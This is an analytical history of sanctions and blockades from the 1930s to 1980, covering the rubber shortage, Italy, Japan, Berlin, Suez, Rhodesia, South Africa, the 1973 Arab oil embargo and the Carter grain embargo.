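PSLC, a teaching site on polymers, gives GR-S output as 3,721 tons in 1942, 182,259 in 1943 and 670,268 in 1944. The country therefore had to rely on its existing rubber supplies for about two years. Ships brought out 114,000 tons of raw rubber before Singapore fell. The Rubber Survey Committee, which reported to the president in 1942, recommended a national speed limit of 35 miles an hour, an average of no more than 5,000 miles a year for each car, and petrol rationing, which was meant to save tyres.

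Time's *Rubber Toward a Triumph* reported that Buna-S sold for 36 cents a pound during the war, while natural rubber had averaged nearer 10 cents in peacetime. Accounts of the total cost differ widely. American Affairs puts the 51 plants at about a third of the cost of the Manhattan Project, while NIST, the American standards institute, says the whole rubber programme cost as much as the atomic bomb. The figures may cover different things. Large truck and aircraft tyres still needed some natural rubber.

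### Sanctions on Italy and the fear of blockade

Germany in 1914 and the United States in 1942 built most of their capacity to make synthetic materials after their imports were cut off. In the 1930s several governments started building before any cutoff, because they had seen what the First World War blockade did to Germany and because the victors had given the League of Nations a standing power to isolate countries economically. The League's founders hoped the threat of isolation would deter aggressors in peacetime.

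Italy's invasion of Ethiopia in October 1935 tested that. League members stopped selling Italy arms, lending it money and buying its goods. They also banned exports of a few materials, including rubber, tin and nickel, but kept selling it oil, coal and steel. According to Iacoviello, they left out oil because they feared a ban would damage their own economies and widen the war. A ban might also have been ineffective, because the United States was outside the League and could have sold Italy the oil instead.

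The sanctions hurt Italy's trade and drained its gold reserves, and the government asked citizens to give up their wedding rings to replenish them. Iacoviello calls the economic repercussions severe but judges the measures too limited to do the fascist regime much damage. Both judgments can be true when the losses fall on the public rather than the rulers. Italian troops entered Addis Ababa in May 1936, and the League dropped the sanctions in July.

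Mussolini later reportedly told Hitler that an oil ban would have forced him out of Ethiopia within a week. In February 1936, however, the League's own experts estimated that a ban would take about three and a half months to work, and only if the Americans kept their sales to normal levels. A ban that began that month would have taken effect after Addis Ababa had fallen. The League would have had to include oil in its sanctions from the start to have a real chance.

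The historian Nicholas Mulder argues in *The Economic Weapon* (2022) that fear of blockade and sanctions helped to bring on the war they were meant to prevent. German, Italian and Japanese leaders wanted supplies that no foreign navy or committee could cut off. They could not find enough oil, ore and grain inside their own borders, so the search for self-sufficiency became a reason to seize them abroad. The Germans called this goal *Blockadefestigkeit*, or resistance to blockade. Krammer's finding that the German military resolved after 1918 never again to depend on foreign oil supports part of this argument.

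Other evidence fits this account less well. Hitler had written about conquering land in the east in the 1920s, and the Japanese army seized Manchuria in 1931, four years before the League imposed sanctions on Italy. A shortage of foreign currency also explains a good deal. In *The Wages of Destruction* (2006), Adam Tooze emphasizes that this shortage made imports hard for Germany to pay for, whether or not anyone threatened to stop them. Germany's preparations were also rather thin for a government supposedly obsessed with blockade. The Bombing Survey found that it went to war with two or three months' supply of rubber and a plan for short campaigns.

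Mulder could answer that short campaigns were themselves preparation for blockade, because they captured the resources these governments needed. That is partly right, and fear of blockade probably helps to explain where and when they attacked, but that fear is a weaker explanation of why they wanted empires at all.

The narrower point about preparation holds whatever the origins of the war. A threat can only coerce a government that believes it. If that government believes the threat but does not intend to yield, it will use the warning for anticipatory hardening, so a threat believed early loses part of its force before the sender carries it out. In the inequality used earlier, a perfect cutoff had a value of 15 against stakes of 8, and the target yielded. If the target has used the warning to prepare replacements for half the lost supply, the 15 falls to 7.5 and it resists. The money it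 spent on preparing is gone either way, so it does not affect the choice.

Substitutes take time to prepare, so a target's stocks must last until they are ready. Germany's nitrate stocks lasted long enough in 1915, as did the United States' rubber stocks in 1943. In both cases chemists had done the hard work beforehand. A sender that acts without warning leaves the target less time to prepare, but gives up the chance to win a concession by threat alone. Long public disputes give the target plenty of time, as in China's current effort to make its own advanced chips.

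### The oil embargo on Japan

Japan also tried to prepare, and its failure shows that producing a substitute takes much more than known science and state money. Stranges (2003), in *Synthetic Fuel Production in Prewar and World War II Japan*, describes a 1937 plan for 87 plants to make 12.6 million barrels of petrol and fuel oil a year by 1944. Japan built 15, and annual output peaked at 717,000 barrels, less than 6% of the target. Japanese laboratory work was very good, but engineers rushed to build full-sized plants without first learning from pilot plants. Steel and nickel were also scarce, and the navy kept its research secret from civilian scientists.

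Japan therefore still depended on American and Dutch East Indian oil in July 1941, when its troops moved into southern Indochina. The United States froze Japanese assets and stopped oil exports to Japan, and Britain and the Dutch followed. Japan needed about 30 million barrels a year and produced 2.5 million at home. The Bombing Survey puts Japan's stocks at the end of 1941 at 43 million barrels, which would have lasted about 19 months. Stranges gives 60 million, or about 26 months.

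This was a much stronger measure than the League's. The embargo covered oil, the commodity that mattered most, leaked very little, and alarmed the people with power because the navy's own fuel was running down. In November Japan offered to withdraw its troops from southern Indochina if the oil flowed again. Washington also wanted them out of China, where the army had been fighting since 1937 and had built its political power on its victories. To the army's leaders, that meant giving up close to everything they had fought for.

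Instead of yielding or enduring the embargo, Japanese leaders could also seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies, and the fleet still had the fuel to do it. The embargo made this option worse every month. If Japan waited a year, it would have less fuel and face a stronger American navy. The Bombing Survey found that Japanese leaders were in effect committed to war by mid-October. They expected the United States to need 18 months to two years to mount an offensive, then to tire of the losses and settle. Some civilians and naval officers doubted this but were overruled, and Japan attacked while it still had the fuel.

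During the war the United States cut off Japan's supplies by force, and far more completely. Japan began with 6 million tons of merchant shipping and added 4.1 million. It lost 8.9 million, more than half of that to submarines. Tanker losses were especially heavy in 1944. Oil from the south began to decline in August 1943 and had stopped by April 1945. By then, mines dropped by aircraft were also starting to close Japanese harbours. The navy had no fuel for its few remaining warships and was using some of them as anti-aircraft platforms.

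Well-informed officials in Tokyo could see by mid-1944 that the economy was heading for disaster. Japan fought on for another year because the army believed it could still defeat an invasion. The Bombing Survey estimates that the loss of imports alone would have cut war production by 40 to 50% from its peak by August 1945. But American bombers were also burning the cities, and they often wrecked refineries that had no oil and steel mills that had no ore. Japan surrendered after two atomic bombs and a Soviet declaration of war, so nobody can say what the blockade would have achieved by itself or how long it would have taken.

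The closest thing to an answer comes from the Japanese-held islands that American forces bypassed. The garrisons there received only occasional deliveries by submarine. Their food ran out, and on some islands the men turned to cannibalism. Even so, the garrisons on Truk and Wake surrendered only after Japan did.

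## Berlin, Suez, Rhodesia and South Africa, 1948–1990

The United States could starve the garrisons on Truk and Wake because it controlled the sea and air around them. In June 1948 the Soviet Union closed the land and water routes into West Berlin but left the air routes open.

### Berlin

Berlin lay a hundred miles inside the Soviet occupation zone of Germany, but American, British and French troops held its western sectors. The three Western powers had just introduced a new currency, the Deutsche Mark, as a step towards a West German state. Just before midnight on 23 June the Soviet authorities cut off electricity to the western sectors. The next day they blamed "technical difficulties" for stopping road, rail and water traffic, according to the University of Birmingham's *Cold War History*. They offered to lift the blockade if the Deutsche Mark left West Berlin. The Los Angeles Times'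 *When Wings Saved Berlin* also lists larger aims: to get the Allies out of the city, stop the plan for a West German government and nudge Western Europe towards neutrality. West Berlin had enough food for 36 days and coal for 45, according to Lumen Learning's *The Berlin Blockade*.

*Coal, Calories and Candy Bombers* (2018), by the British Foreign Office's historians, puts the city's needs at 4,500 tonnes a day, later 5,000. About 2,000 tonnes of that was food and most of the rest was coal. By the end of August, the airlift was delivering more than 4,500 tons a day. Fog cut daily deliveries to below 4,000 in November, but by April 1949 they had reached nearly 8,000. In all, 277,804 flights carried 2.3 million tonnes, or about eight tonnes each.

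The Soviet air force could have stopped the flights only by attacking them, and the four powers had agreed on the air corridors in 1945. President Truman also sent B-29s, a type of bomber that could carry atomic weapons, to Britain. *Blockaded Victors*, by Müller-Toovey, Hansen and colleagues, describes both the blockade and the airlift as measures that each side deliberately kept short of fighting. This restraint favored the Western powers because they had the aircraft to supply the city.

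The blockade was also incomplete on the ground. People could still cross between sectors, and European Aviation History's *Economics in Blockaded Berlin* (2024) describes housing blocks that straddled the sector borders and gave the black market ample opportunities. The historian William Stivers argued in *The Incomplete Blockade* (1997) that West Berliners got a good deal of their supplies from the Soviet zone. The Soviets offered them ration cards if they registered in the East, though the Foreign Office historians say only 20,000 accepted. The Soviets seem to have wanted to win over the Berliners as well as put pressure on the Allies, and sealing the city completely would have turned the Berliners against them.

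Meanwhile the Allies imposed their own embargo by stopping rail freight from the British and American zones to the Soviet zone. The Past's *The bridge that saved a city* reports that eastern Germany's supply of coal and steel dried up over the following months. According to *Blockaded Victors*, the Soviet leadership had to recognise by December that the blockade was not working. In January 1949 Stalin answered questions from an American journalist without mentioning the currency. The four powers then agreed to lift both blockades on 12 May.

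Stalin got a meeting of foreign ministers but did not get the Deutsche Mark out of West Berlin. The Western powers had signed the North Atlantic Treaty in April 1949, and West Germany came into being that year. The Western counter-embargo may have been a small success, since it demanded only the end of a blockade that was achieving nothing. But Stalin had enough reason to stop without it, and its effect is very hard to separate from that of his other reasons.

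### Suez

In 1956 the United States got much more from Britain by refusing to lend it money. In July, Egypt had nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal. Israel invaded Egypt on 29 October, by secret arrangement with Britain and France, which began their own attack two days later. The United States opposed the operation and sponsored a United Nations resolution calling for a ceasefire and withdrawal.

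Britain's weak point was the pound. The Bank of England held it at $2.80 by buying pounds with its dollar reserves, which it tried to keep above $2 billion. Boughton (2001) explains in *Was Suez in 1956 the First Financial Crisis of the Twenty-First Century?* that markets would read a fall below that level as a sign of devaluation. Britain was earning more abroad than it spent, but holders of pounds were selling because they expected others to sell.

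eoinaldo, in *A War on Two Fronts*, puts the loss of reserves at $57 million in September, $84 million in October and $279 million in November. (The blog dates the last of these losses to the first few days of November, but it is the figure for the whole month.) Harold Macmillan, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, had assumed that Washington would help. George Humphrey, the American Treasury Secretary, replied that support would come when Britain was "conforming to rather than defying the United Nations".

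Macmillan had to publish the November losses on 4 December. The day before, the cabinet agreed to withdraw its troops by 22 December. Humphrey had been warning that Britain could not safely draw more than $561 million from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). At a meeting on 3 December, he abruptly offered to support that sum plus a further $739 million on stand-by, and the run on the pound ended.

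This is among the clearest successes of economic coercion on record. Britain had no other lender of that size, and the IMF would not lend without American support. The minister who watched the reserves fall sat in the cabinet that had to decide. The United States demanded only that Britain leave Egypt, and relief followed within hours. Britain also expected to remain an American ally, so it had less reason to fear that one concession would invite further demands. *Serious About Sanctions* (Drezner 1998) makes the same point about allies generally.

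Historians disagree mainly about why Britain accepted the ceasefire of 6 November, four weeks before it decided to withdraw. Macmillan told the cabinet that Britain had lost about $280 million in a week, roughly three times the true figure. Ministers also faced a Soviet threat of rocket attack and a split in their own party, and they had lost their pretext because Egypt and Israel had stopped fighting. Financial pressure therefore explains the withdrawal better than the ceasefire. Kunz (2011) concludes that American economic pressure caused the withdrawal, but blames Britain's vulnerability on misguided British decisions as well as weak finances. France had arranged an IMF credit in October, before the invasion, but Macmillan had not arranged one for Britain.

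### Rhodesia

Nine years after the Suez crisis, Britain imposed sanctions of its own. On 11 November 1965 the white-minority government of Rhodesia, a British colony in southern Africa, declared independence to avoid majority rule. Britain stopped buying Rhodesian tobacco and sugar and banned oil sales, and the prime minister, Harold Wilson, predicted that the sanctions would bring results within weeks rather than months. The UN Security Council made some sanctions compulsory in 1966 and extended them to nearly all trade in 1968.

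After a bad first year under sanctions, the Rhodesian economy grew by roughly 6% a year until 1974. Tobacco growers, who had produced the main export, did badly, so the government bought and stored their crop and encouraged them to plant maize and cotton. It rationed foreign currency and licensed imports, which protected local factories as a high tariff would have. Manufacturers began to make clothing, tools and processed food that the country had previously imported. Hoogvelt and Child (1973) thought that, by forcing this kind of industrial growth, sanctions might do more for the African population in the long run than the settlement then on offer.

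They also judged that a complete blockade would make the economy collapse, but that nobody could impose one while Rhodesia bordered South Africa and Portuguese Mozambique. From 1966 the Royal Navy patrolled off Beira, the Mozambican port with a pipeline to Rhodesia, and kept tankers away for nine years, but oil still reached Rhodesia through South Africa and another Mozambican port, Lourenço Marques. An official inquiry under Thomas Bingham reported in 1978 that subsidiaries of Shell and of BP, in which the British state owned a large stake, had helped to supply this oil, and that British officials had known about some of the arrangements.

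Portugal's dictatorship fell in 1974. Mozambique became independent the next year and closed its border with Rhodesia in 1976, and guerrillas fighting for majority rule in Rhodesia used Mozambique as a base. Rhodesia now depended almost entirely on South Africa, whose prime minister, John Vorster, wanted a settlement before the war spread. In 1976 Vorster slowed Rhodesia's rail traffic and held back fuel and ammunition. That September Ian Smith, the Rhodesian prime minister, publicly accepted majority rule within two years, after rejecting the principle through a decade of UN sanctions. South Africa had more power to coerce Rhodesia than the Security Council did, because it controlled the supplies still getting in.

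Smith then tried to set the terms himself. A government under a black prime minister, Abel Muzorewa, took office in 1979, but whites kept control of the army and civil service. Other countries did not recognise it or lift sanctions, and the war went on. A conference at Lancaster House in London produced a settlement that December, and Robert Mugabe won the election that followed.

William Minter and Elizabeth Schmidt argued in *When Sanctions Worked* (1988) that the sanctions on Rhodesia had more effect than is usually recognized. They made fuel, spare parts and foreign currency more expensive for a government that was paying for a war, and the other side could offer to lift them during the negotiations. But the government had lived with them comfortably until the war began to take white men away from farms and offices. It is hard to see why it would have yielded in 1979 without the guerrillas.

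### Galtung's theory and the rally effect

The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung published *On the Effects of International Economic Sanctions* in 1967, when the measures against Rhodesia were barely a year old. He used them to question what he called the "naive theory" of economic warfare. According to this theory, sanctions deprive people of things they value, the deprivation splits the society politically, and the split forces its leaders to give in. Greater deprivation should therefore cause a deeper split, just as heavier bombing is supposed to break an enemy sooner.

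Galtung objected that deprivation may unite a society first and divide it only much later, if at all. He thought unity more likely when people see the sanctions as an attack on the whole group and not just on its rulers, feel little attachment to the country imposing them, and believe that their own cause is better than the alternative. Political scientists now call this the rally effect. It gives the target country time to find substitutes and organize smuggling, so its population can be poorer but better able to resist in the third year of sanctions than in the first.

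White Rhodesians fitted all three conditions, though more of them opposed majority rule than identified with Rhodesia's cause. Smith's party won every seat reserved for white voters in 1970, 1974 and 1977, but it had also won them all in May 1965, before sanctions began. The results therefore show that years of sanctions did not reduce the party's support, but not that sanctions increased it. Black Rhodesians, about 95% of the population, had almost no say in these elections, and many of their leaders supported the sanctions.

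Galtung found the same pattern a generation later in Serbia. In *Economic sanctions* (2006, first written in 1993), he reports from conversations there that even the democratic opposition to Slobodan Milošević considered the UN sanctions unjust. This evidence is only suggestive, because it doesn't show what the opposition would have thought without the sanctions.

Like Baldwin after him, Galtung saw that sanctions can also signal disapproval, which Nossal (1989) quotes him as calling their "expressive function". Gerald Schneider, who compared sanctions from 1949 to 2023, found that they had only limited success during the Cold War, when Galtung wrote, and suggests that this partly explains Galtung's pessimism.

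### South Africa

South Africa, which had kept Rhodesia supplied, was itself a difficult target. It had gold, diamonds and coal, but no oil. Arab producers stopped selling it oil in 1973 because of apartheid, its system of white rule and racial segregation. Iran promptly sold it more, and kept selling after the other members of OPEC, the oil exporters' group, joined the ban in 1977. TIME's *A Golden Bonanza* reported that the rise in oil prices had also helped push up the price of gold, so South Africa was at first richer under the embargo.

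That ended with the Iranian revolution of 1979. South Africa's government had already begun storing oil in disused coal mines, and it now bought from anyone who would sell. Desai describes in *The Present in the Past* how tankers covered their names and unloaded at a buoy off Durban under code names. One of them, the Salem, delivered 180,392 tonnes there in December 1979, filled its tanks with water and sank off Senegal three weeks later. The oil belonged to Shell, and fraudsters had sold it to South Africa for $43 million. More regular suppliers charged for the risk. Koch reports that one broker earned $7.5 million a month for arranging 120,000 barrels a day of Saudi oil, or about $2 a barrel when oil cost more than $30.

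Commissions were only part of the premium South Africa paid for oil. President P. W. Botha said in 1986 that the country had paid R22 billion more than normal between 1973 and 1984. That is nearly R2 billion a year, or roughly 3% of 1980 GDP. The total is a politician's rounded figure, and Botha did not explain what he meant by normal. Politicsweb's *BP in SA in the final decade of apartheid* explains that the state paid oil companies a premium and recovered it through fuel levies, so motorists bore the cost and BP was largely protected.

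South Africa also made fuel from coal at Sasol, a state company that used the Fischer–Tropsch process. Its first plant opened in 1955. The government ordered a much larger one after the 1973 embargo and then another, and they started up in 1980 and 1982. Together the plants supplied perhaps a third of the country's motor fuel. Sasol had cheap coal and 25 years' experience, and its plants, unlike the German ones, were not bombed from the air, though guerrillas of the African National Congress (ANC) blew up some of its fuel tanks in 1980. Sasol's fuel was expensive, but with Sasol, the stockpile and the smugglers, South Africa never ran out of fuel.

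Foreign loans were harder to replace. The Overseas Development Institute found that loans had risen from 40% of South Africa's foreign liabilities in 1970 to over 70% in 1984, and that its foreign debt was $23 billion. Much of it was due within a year, and the borrowers relied on banks to renew it. Black townships had been in revolt since 1984, and in July 1985 the government declared a state of emergency. Chase Manhattan, an American bank, then stopped renewing its South African loans, and other banks followed. In August Botha gave a defiant speech that disappointed hopes of reform, and the rand fell sharply. On 1 September South Africa suspended repayment of about $14 billion. Later agreements let it repay slowly, but it could no longer borrow much abroad and had to export more than it imported to pay what it owed.

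The banks acted because campaigners had pressed them to leave and because they were afraid of losing their money, not because a sanctions law required it. The main government sanctions came afterwards, including a 1986 American law that banned new investment and many imports. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that South Africa replaced most of its lost exports within two years, though it had to offer discounts and pay for longer journeys.

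In February 1990 a new president, F. W. de Klerk, legalised the ANC and released Nelson Mandela. *Sanctions on South Africa* (Levy 1999) concludes that sanctions probably played a very small part in these changes. Their economic effect was limited, the changes came years after they began, and the collapse of the communist bloc is a better explanation. White leaders had feared that the ANC, which had Soviet backing, would bring communism to South Africa, and that fear made much less sense after 1989. According to AIER's summary of research by Anton Lowenberg and William Kaempfer, departing foreign companies sold their assets cheaply to South Africans, and sanctions might even have strengthened the government.

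Iacoviello says sanctions ultimately contributed to ending apartheid. The economist Peter van Bergeijk, whom Desai quotes, put the direct cost of the oil embargo in the 1980s at $15 to 20 billion, as much as South Africa's whole foreign debt, and argued that the 1985 crisis would probably not have happened without it. His argument assumes the government would have used the savings to borrow less. Hennie van Vuuren, in *Apartheid Guns and Money*, stresses how well the secret networks worked and thinks the regime might have lasted another 10 or 20 years. A review of the book in *The Round Table* responds that the premium South Africa paid for oil was one of the pressures that made this unlikely.

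Levy's argument about timing counts strongly against the trade bans having worked, but less against the loss of credit, because a country that cannot borrow falls further behind each year. The end of the Cold War explains why de Klerk acted in 1990 rather than 1987, but not why the government needed a way out. The township revolt, the strikes and the stagnant economy seem more important in explaining that, and the revolt also set off the banks' withdrawal. Nobody can work out what financial pressure would have achieved without internal resistance, because without the resistance most lenders would have stayed.

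## The oil embargo of 1973 and the grain embargo of 1980

Arab governments began an oil embargo in October 1973 to make Israel leave the territories it had occupied in the war of June 1967. The main targets were the United States and the Netherlands, and South Africa was a minor one. Some of the same governments had refused to sell oil to Israel's supporters during the 1967 war, and had gained nothing by it.

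### The failure of 1967

On the second day of the 1967 war, a rumour spread that American and British aircraft were helping Israel. Iraq, Kuwait, Algeria and other Arab producers stopped selling oil to the United States and Britain, and some also to West Germany. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *The oil weapon* (2005), they did not cut production, enforce the ban or keep it going long enough to hurt. Oil that reached a permitted European port could therefore be sent on to a forbidden one. The Emir of Kuwait even suggested to the American ambassador that the oil companies alter their shipping papers. The historian Daniel Yergin, quoted in Knowledge Problem's *The Revenue Effect of Oil Embargoes*, found that the companies had redistributed supplies within a month. The governments that imposed the ban lost the most, because they gave up revenue and gained nothing. They lifted it around the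 end of August.

The United States also had spare oil capacity. Regulators in Texas had long kept wells below full output to support the price, and could allow them to produce more in a crisis. This spare capacity mattered more than the size of a disruption. In November 1956, when the Suez war closed the canal and saboteurs damaged a pipeline in Syria, the world lost about 10% of its oil output. Other producers made up the loss by February, and the price rose by only 25 cents a barrel.

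By 1972 American demand for oil had caught up with supply, Texas had lifted its limits on production, and no spare capacity was left. Net imports supplied 22% of American oil in 1965 and 37% in 1973, according to Resources' *Reflections on the Oil Shock of 40 Years Ago*.

### A ban on buyers and a cut in output

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Oil & Gas Journal's *The 1973 oil embargo* (2005) describes the oil producers' response. On 16 October the Persian Gulf states, including Iran, raised their posted price by 70%. The next day the Arab producers except Iraq agreed to pump 5% less than in September, and to cut another 5% each month until they got what they wanted. Saudi Arabia still opposed banning exports to particular countries. On 19 October President Nixon asked Congress for $2.2 billion in military aid for Israel, and the Saudis stopped all oil shipments to the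 United States.

The producers soon extended the ban to the Netherlands. *The Netherlands and the Oil Crisis* (Hellema, Wiebes and Witte, 2004) describes how the Dutch had openly blamed Egypt and Syria for the war and secretly sent Israel ammunition and spare parts. Rotterdam also refined and distributed oil for much of north-western Europe.

Oil companies could largely undo the ban on selling to named countries by exchanging cargoes, sending Arab oil to permitted buyers and other oil to forbidden ones. They could not undo the cut in output, because it reduced the total amount of oil for sale.

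The Dutch case best shows how oil companies blunted the embargo by rerouting supplies. About two-thirds of the crude oil landed in the Netherlands came from Arab countries, so a ban without rerouting would have been disastrous. *Protecting the U.S. Petroleum Market Against Future Denials of Imports* (Mendershausen and Nehring, 1974) found that Dutch crude imports fell by 14%, from 2.1 million barrels a day before the embargo to 1.8 million between December and March. Much of this oil was for re-export, and even the reduced amount was well above what the Dutch used. The Harvard professor Robert Stobaugh told the US Senate that the companies had "lived up to the letter of the embargo, but frustrated the intent". Anthony Sampson explains in *The Reckoning* that Shell tripled its deliveries from Nigeria and doubled those from Iran, under a rule of "equal misery" for all its customers.

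Shell and BP applied the same rule to Britain, which the Arab producers had classed as friendly. The prime minister, Edward Heath, summoned the heads of both companies and insisted on full supplies. Eric Drake of BP, which was half state-owned, replied that he would need written instructions naming the countries that should go short instead, and Heath gave up.

After oil was rerouted, the United States lost a somewhat larger share of its supply than other importers did. Direct shipments from Arab countries fell from 1,006,000 barrels a day in the first ten months of 1973 to 65,000 in early 1974, so the ban stopped nearly all of them. Iran doubled its shipments to 396,000 barrels a day and Indonesia sent a third more, but Canada sent less, and imports from all non-Arab countries rose by only 44,000 barrels a day. Total American imports fell by 15%, but the country still produced most of its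 own oil, and Sampson puts the loss at 7.4% of total supply. American officials had expected to lose about 12%.

Mendershausen and Nehring point out that the Arab governments could not have stopped a loaded tanker from sailing to New Jersey. They relied on the oil companies to enforce the ban, and the companies obeyed because they feared losing their concessions. Stobaugh thought the ban was easier for Saudi Arabia to enforce because it had only four companies to deal with. Washington never ordered the oil companies to favour American customers, and its own rules discouraged imports by making companies share crude oil with their competitors. In Time's *Facing the Shortage Alone*, a spokesman for Phillips Petroleum said that several large companies were holding back imports for this reason.

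### The price and the queues

In November 1973 the Arab members of OPEC produced 4.4 million barrels a day less than in September, a loss of 7.5% of world output. Corbett, in *Oil Shock of 1973-74*, gives the price as $2.90 a barrel before the embargo and $11.65 in January 1974. If the shortfall had caused the whole increase, the short-run elasticity of demand would have been

ln(0.925) / ln(11.65 / 2.90) ≈ −0.06

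which means that a 10% rise in price reduced oil use by only about half a per cent. That is low but believable for a few winter months, when people still have the same cars, boilers and journeys to work. The real response was probably a little greater, because some of the increase came before the cut and because frightened buyers were hoarding.

Monthly figures show that the cut in oil output was deep, but only for about two months, so it barely shows over a longer period. *Resources* disputes that there was much of a cut, since OPEC's output stayed roughly level during the war and for some time afterwards, but the monthly figures contradict this. The economist Lutz Kilian objects more persuasively that Saudi and Kuwaiti output had been unusually high in September and would have fallen somewhat anyway.

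The cut was profitable for the producers. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait reduced their output by about 30%, but selling 70% of the oil at four times the price brings in 2.8 times the revenue. Most states that withhold resources lose money by doing so, as the producers did with their ban in 1967. In 1973 they had no financial reason to stop.

As coercion, however, the cut had a serious flaw, because a government paid the world price whether or not it did what the Arab producers wanted. In the inequality used earlier, p, the chance that yielding brings relief, was close to zero for any single importer where the price of oil was concerned. Iraq complained at the time that the cut punished friends and enemies alike, and then raised its own output by 36,000 barrels a day. The producers could reward a friendly country only with a larger quota, which the companies' "equal misery" rule made nearly worthless.

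Americans remember the queues for petrol more than its price. The Nixon administration had introduced price controls in 1971, and more than 1,000 filling stations had closed for lack of petrol by June 1973, four months before the embargo. The controls stopped sellers from raising prices until demand matched supply, so drivers had to queue. The economists H. E. Frech and William Lee later estimated that waiting added 12% to the cost of petrol in American cities in December 1973 and 50% in March 1974. Yet Mendershausen and Nehring found that Americans used only about 1% less petrol than in the previous winter, or 4.5% less than the trend implied. The shortage was modest, and the price controls caused much of the disruption.

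### Demands and results

The Arab oil ministers announced that the cuts would continue until Israel had left all the territories it occupied in 1967 and the Palestinians had regained their rights. They made further demands of countries that wanted to be treated as friends.

| Demand | Result by mid-1974 |
|---|---|
| Israel leaves all the territory occupied in June 1967 | Israel pulled back from the Suez Canal and from a strip of the Golan Heights, and kept the rest |
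| The Palestinians regain their rights | Europe and Japan endorsed the principle, but nothing changed for the Palestinians |
| An even-handed American policy | The United States mediated both Israeli pullbacks and went on arming Israel |
| Friendly countries break with Israel and press Washington to change its policy | Britain, France, Spain and Japan became "friendly" without breaking with Israel |

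On 6 November the nine members of the European Community called on Israel to end its occupation and recognised the legitimate rights of the Palestinians. On 22 November Japan went further and said it might reconsider its policy towards Israel. The producers then exempted most of the Community, and later Japan, from further cuts.

Oil & Gas Journal dismisses these statements as old policy, since the governments had all supported UN Security Council Resolution 242, which called in 1967 for Israeli withdrawal. That is largely fair, and the Community's members had even agreed on a similar text in 1971, though they did not publish it. But the resolution was ambiguous. The English version called for withdrawal "from territories" and the French version for withdrawal from *the* territories. The Dutch had always preferred the reading that let Israel keep some land, but in November 1973 they signed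 a declaration that leaned toward the French version. The oil cut probably got governments to say in public what most of them already thought in private, a real concession that required little of them.

The American case is harder to judge. In January 1974, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger negotiated an agreement under which Israel withdrew from the Suez Canal. Origins' *The Yom Kippur War and the OPEC Oil Embargo* treats these talks as a response to the embargo, and adds that in March Kissinger told the Saudis they could have new American weapons. Most Arab producers lifted the embargo on the United States on 18 March.

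But Kissinger had other reasons to mediate. Israel had surrounded an Egyptian army, the Soviet Union was threatening to intervene, and Egypt's president seemed willing to change sides in the Cold War. Mendershausen and Nehring considered the chance to push the Soviet Union out of Egypt the most important reason.

The Saudis had also been reducing their demands, from a full Israeli withdrawal in October to a gradual one by December. They worried that expensive oil would ruin Western Europe, encourage substitutes and tempt members of their own coalition to cheat. When they lifted the ban on the United States, Israel and Syria had not yet reached an agreement, and Syria objected. The Saudi oil minister, Ahmad Zaki Yamani, said in May 1974 that "we have not yet realized our goals". The ban on the Netherlands lasted until July.

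Roy Licklider (1988) made the fullest comparison of the targets in *Political Power and the Arab Oil Weapon*. He studied the Netherlands, Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States and found "almost no policy change on the Arab-Israeli dispute". Governments later became friendlier to the Arab states, but Licklider attributes this to the wealth those states gained from higher oil prices. *Political dynamics of economic sanctions*, a study of the Arab embargoes, concludes, however, that scholars have exaggerated how ineffective sanctions are, and that much depends on how senders frame their demands and whether they will negotiate.

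Others credit the embargo with achieving secondary aims. Oil & Gas Journal argues that Arab rulers knew it would not sway Israel and used it mainly to absorb public anger at home and protect their oil installations from sabotage. It served that purpose, so it succeeded by Baldwin's broad standard, but that is not evidence that it worked as coercion. The pressure produced something like Galtung's rally effect among Americans, with polls showing more sympathy for Israel during the embargo than after it. Some Americans called for an invasion of the Gulf oilfields, and British documents show that Washington considered one.

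Government records could settle more of this than further argument about motives. If drafts of the November statements existed before 17 October, the oil cut explains only their timing. If Kissinger's papers show that the oil shortage made him press Israel to give up more land or reach an agreement earlier than he had planned, the embargo helped bring about the January pullback. Policies adopted out of fear of shortage should have faded as oil supplies recovered, but Licklider found that the larger shifts came afterwards. On present evidence, the embargo failed to achieve its main demand but won some public declarations, and it may also have sped up American diplomacy.

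### Stocks, new oilfields and lower use

In November 1974 sixteen importing countries founded the International Energy Agency. Each had to hold emergency oil stocks equal to 60 days of net imports, later raised to 90, and to share supplies if any member lost more than 7% of its supply. Western European governments had required companies to hold stocks since the 1950s, but the United States had kept none for civilians. In 1975 Congress created the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, which stores crude oil in salt caverns in Texas and Louisiana.

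The reserve's caverns can hold 714 million barrels. A full reserve could cover the U.S. loss of early 1974, 900,000 barrels a day, for more than two years, or the entire Arab cut of November 1973 for over five months. By September 2026, during that year's oil shock, the reserve had fallen to 285 million barrels.

High prices did more than government policy to weaken the producers. Oil companies drilled in places that had been too expensive before. By 1985, according to Kemp, Britain was producing 2.6 million barrels a day more than in 1970, Alaska 1.5 million more and Norway 0.8 million more. Krane and Finley (2023), in *3 stunning charts show how the world of gas-guzzling has changed*, put the growth in oil output outside OPEC at 14 million barrels a day within 15 years of the embargo. They calculate that the world now uses 60% less oil for each dollar of economic output than in 1973. Cars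 became more efficient, and power stations switched from oil to coal and nuclear energy.

The embargo and the Iranian revolution of 1979, which doubled the price again, together lost the producers much of their market. OPEC's share of world output fell from 52% in 1973 to 28% in 1985, and its export revenue from $265 billion in 1980 to $72 billion. Saudi Arabia shut down three-quarters of its production between 1981 and 1985 and still could not keep the price up. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 removed nearly 9% of world supply, a larger share than in 1973, but the price only doubled, and Saudi spare capacity made up the loss within about three months.

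### The grain embargo

The oil embargo led some Americans to think their country could use food in the same way. The United States was by far the largest grain exporter, and since the early 1970s the Soviet Union had been buying large amounts to feed its livestock. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, a year in which the Soviet harvest fell from 237 million tonnes to 179 million. On 4 January 1980 President Carter cancelled the sale of 17 million tonnes of grain and allowed only the 8 million that a 1975 agreement guaranteed. American officials hoped that a shortage of feed would force Soviet farmers to slaughter animals and leave shoppers without meat.

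Like the oil ban of 1967, the grain embargo restricted who could buy without cutting the total supply, so other exporters could fill the gap. Argentina's military government refused to take part. Its grain sales to the Soviet Union rose from about 1.4 million tonnes in 1978–79 to 5 million the next trade year and 11 million the year after, at well above American prices. Argentina's usual customers then bought American grain instead, much as the oil companies had exchanged cargoes. Canada, Australia and the European Community had promised not to fill the gap, but they also sold more, and Canada dropped its limit before the end of 1980.

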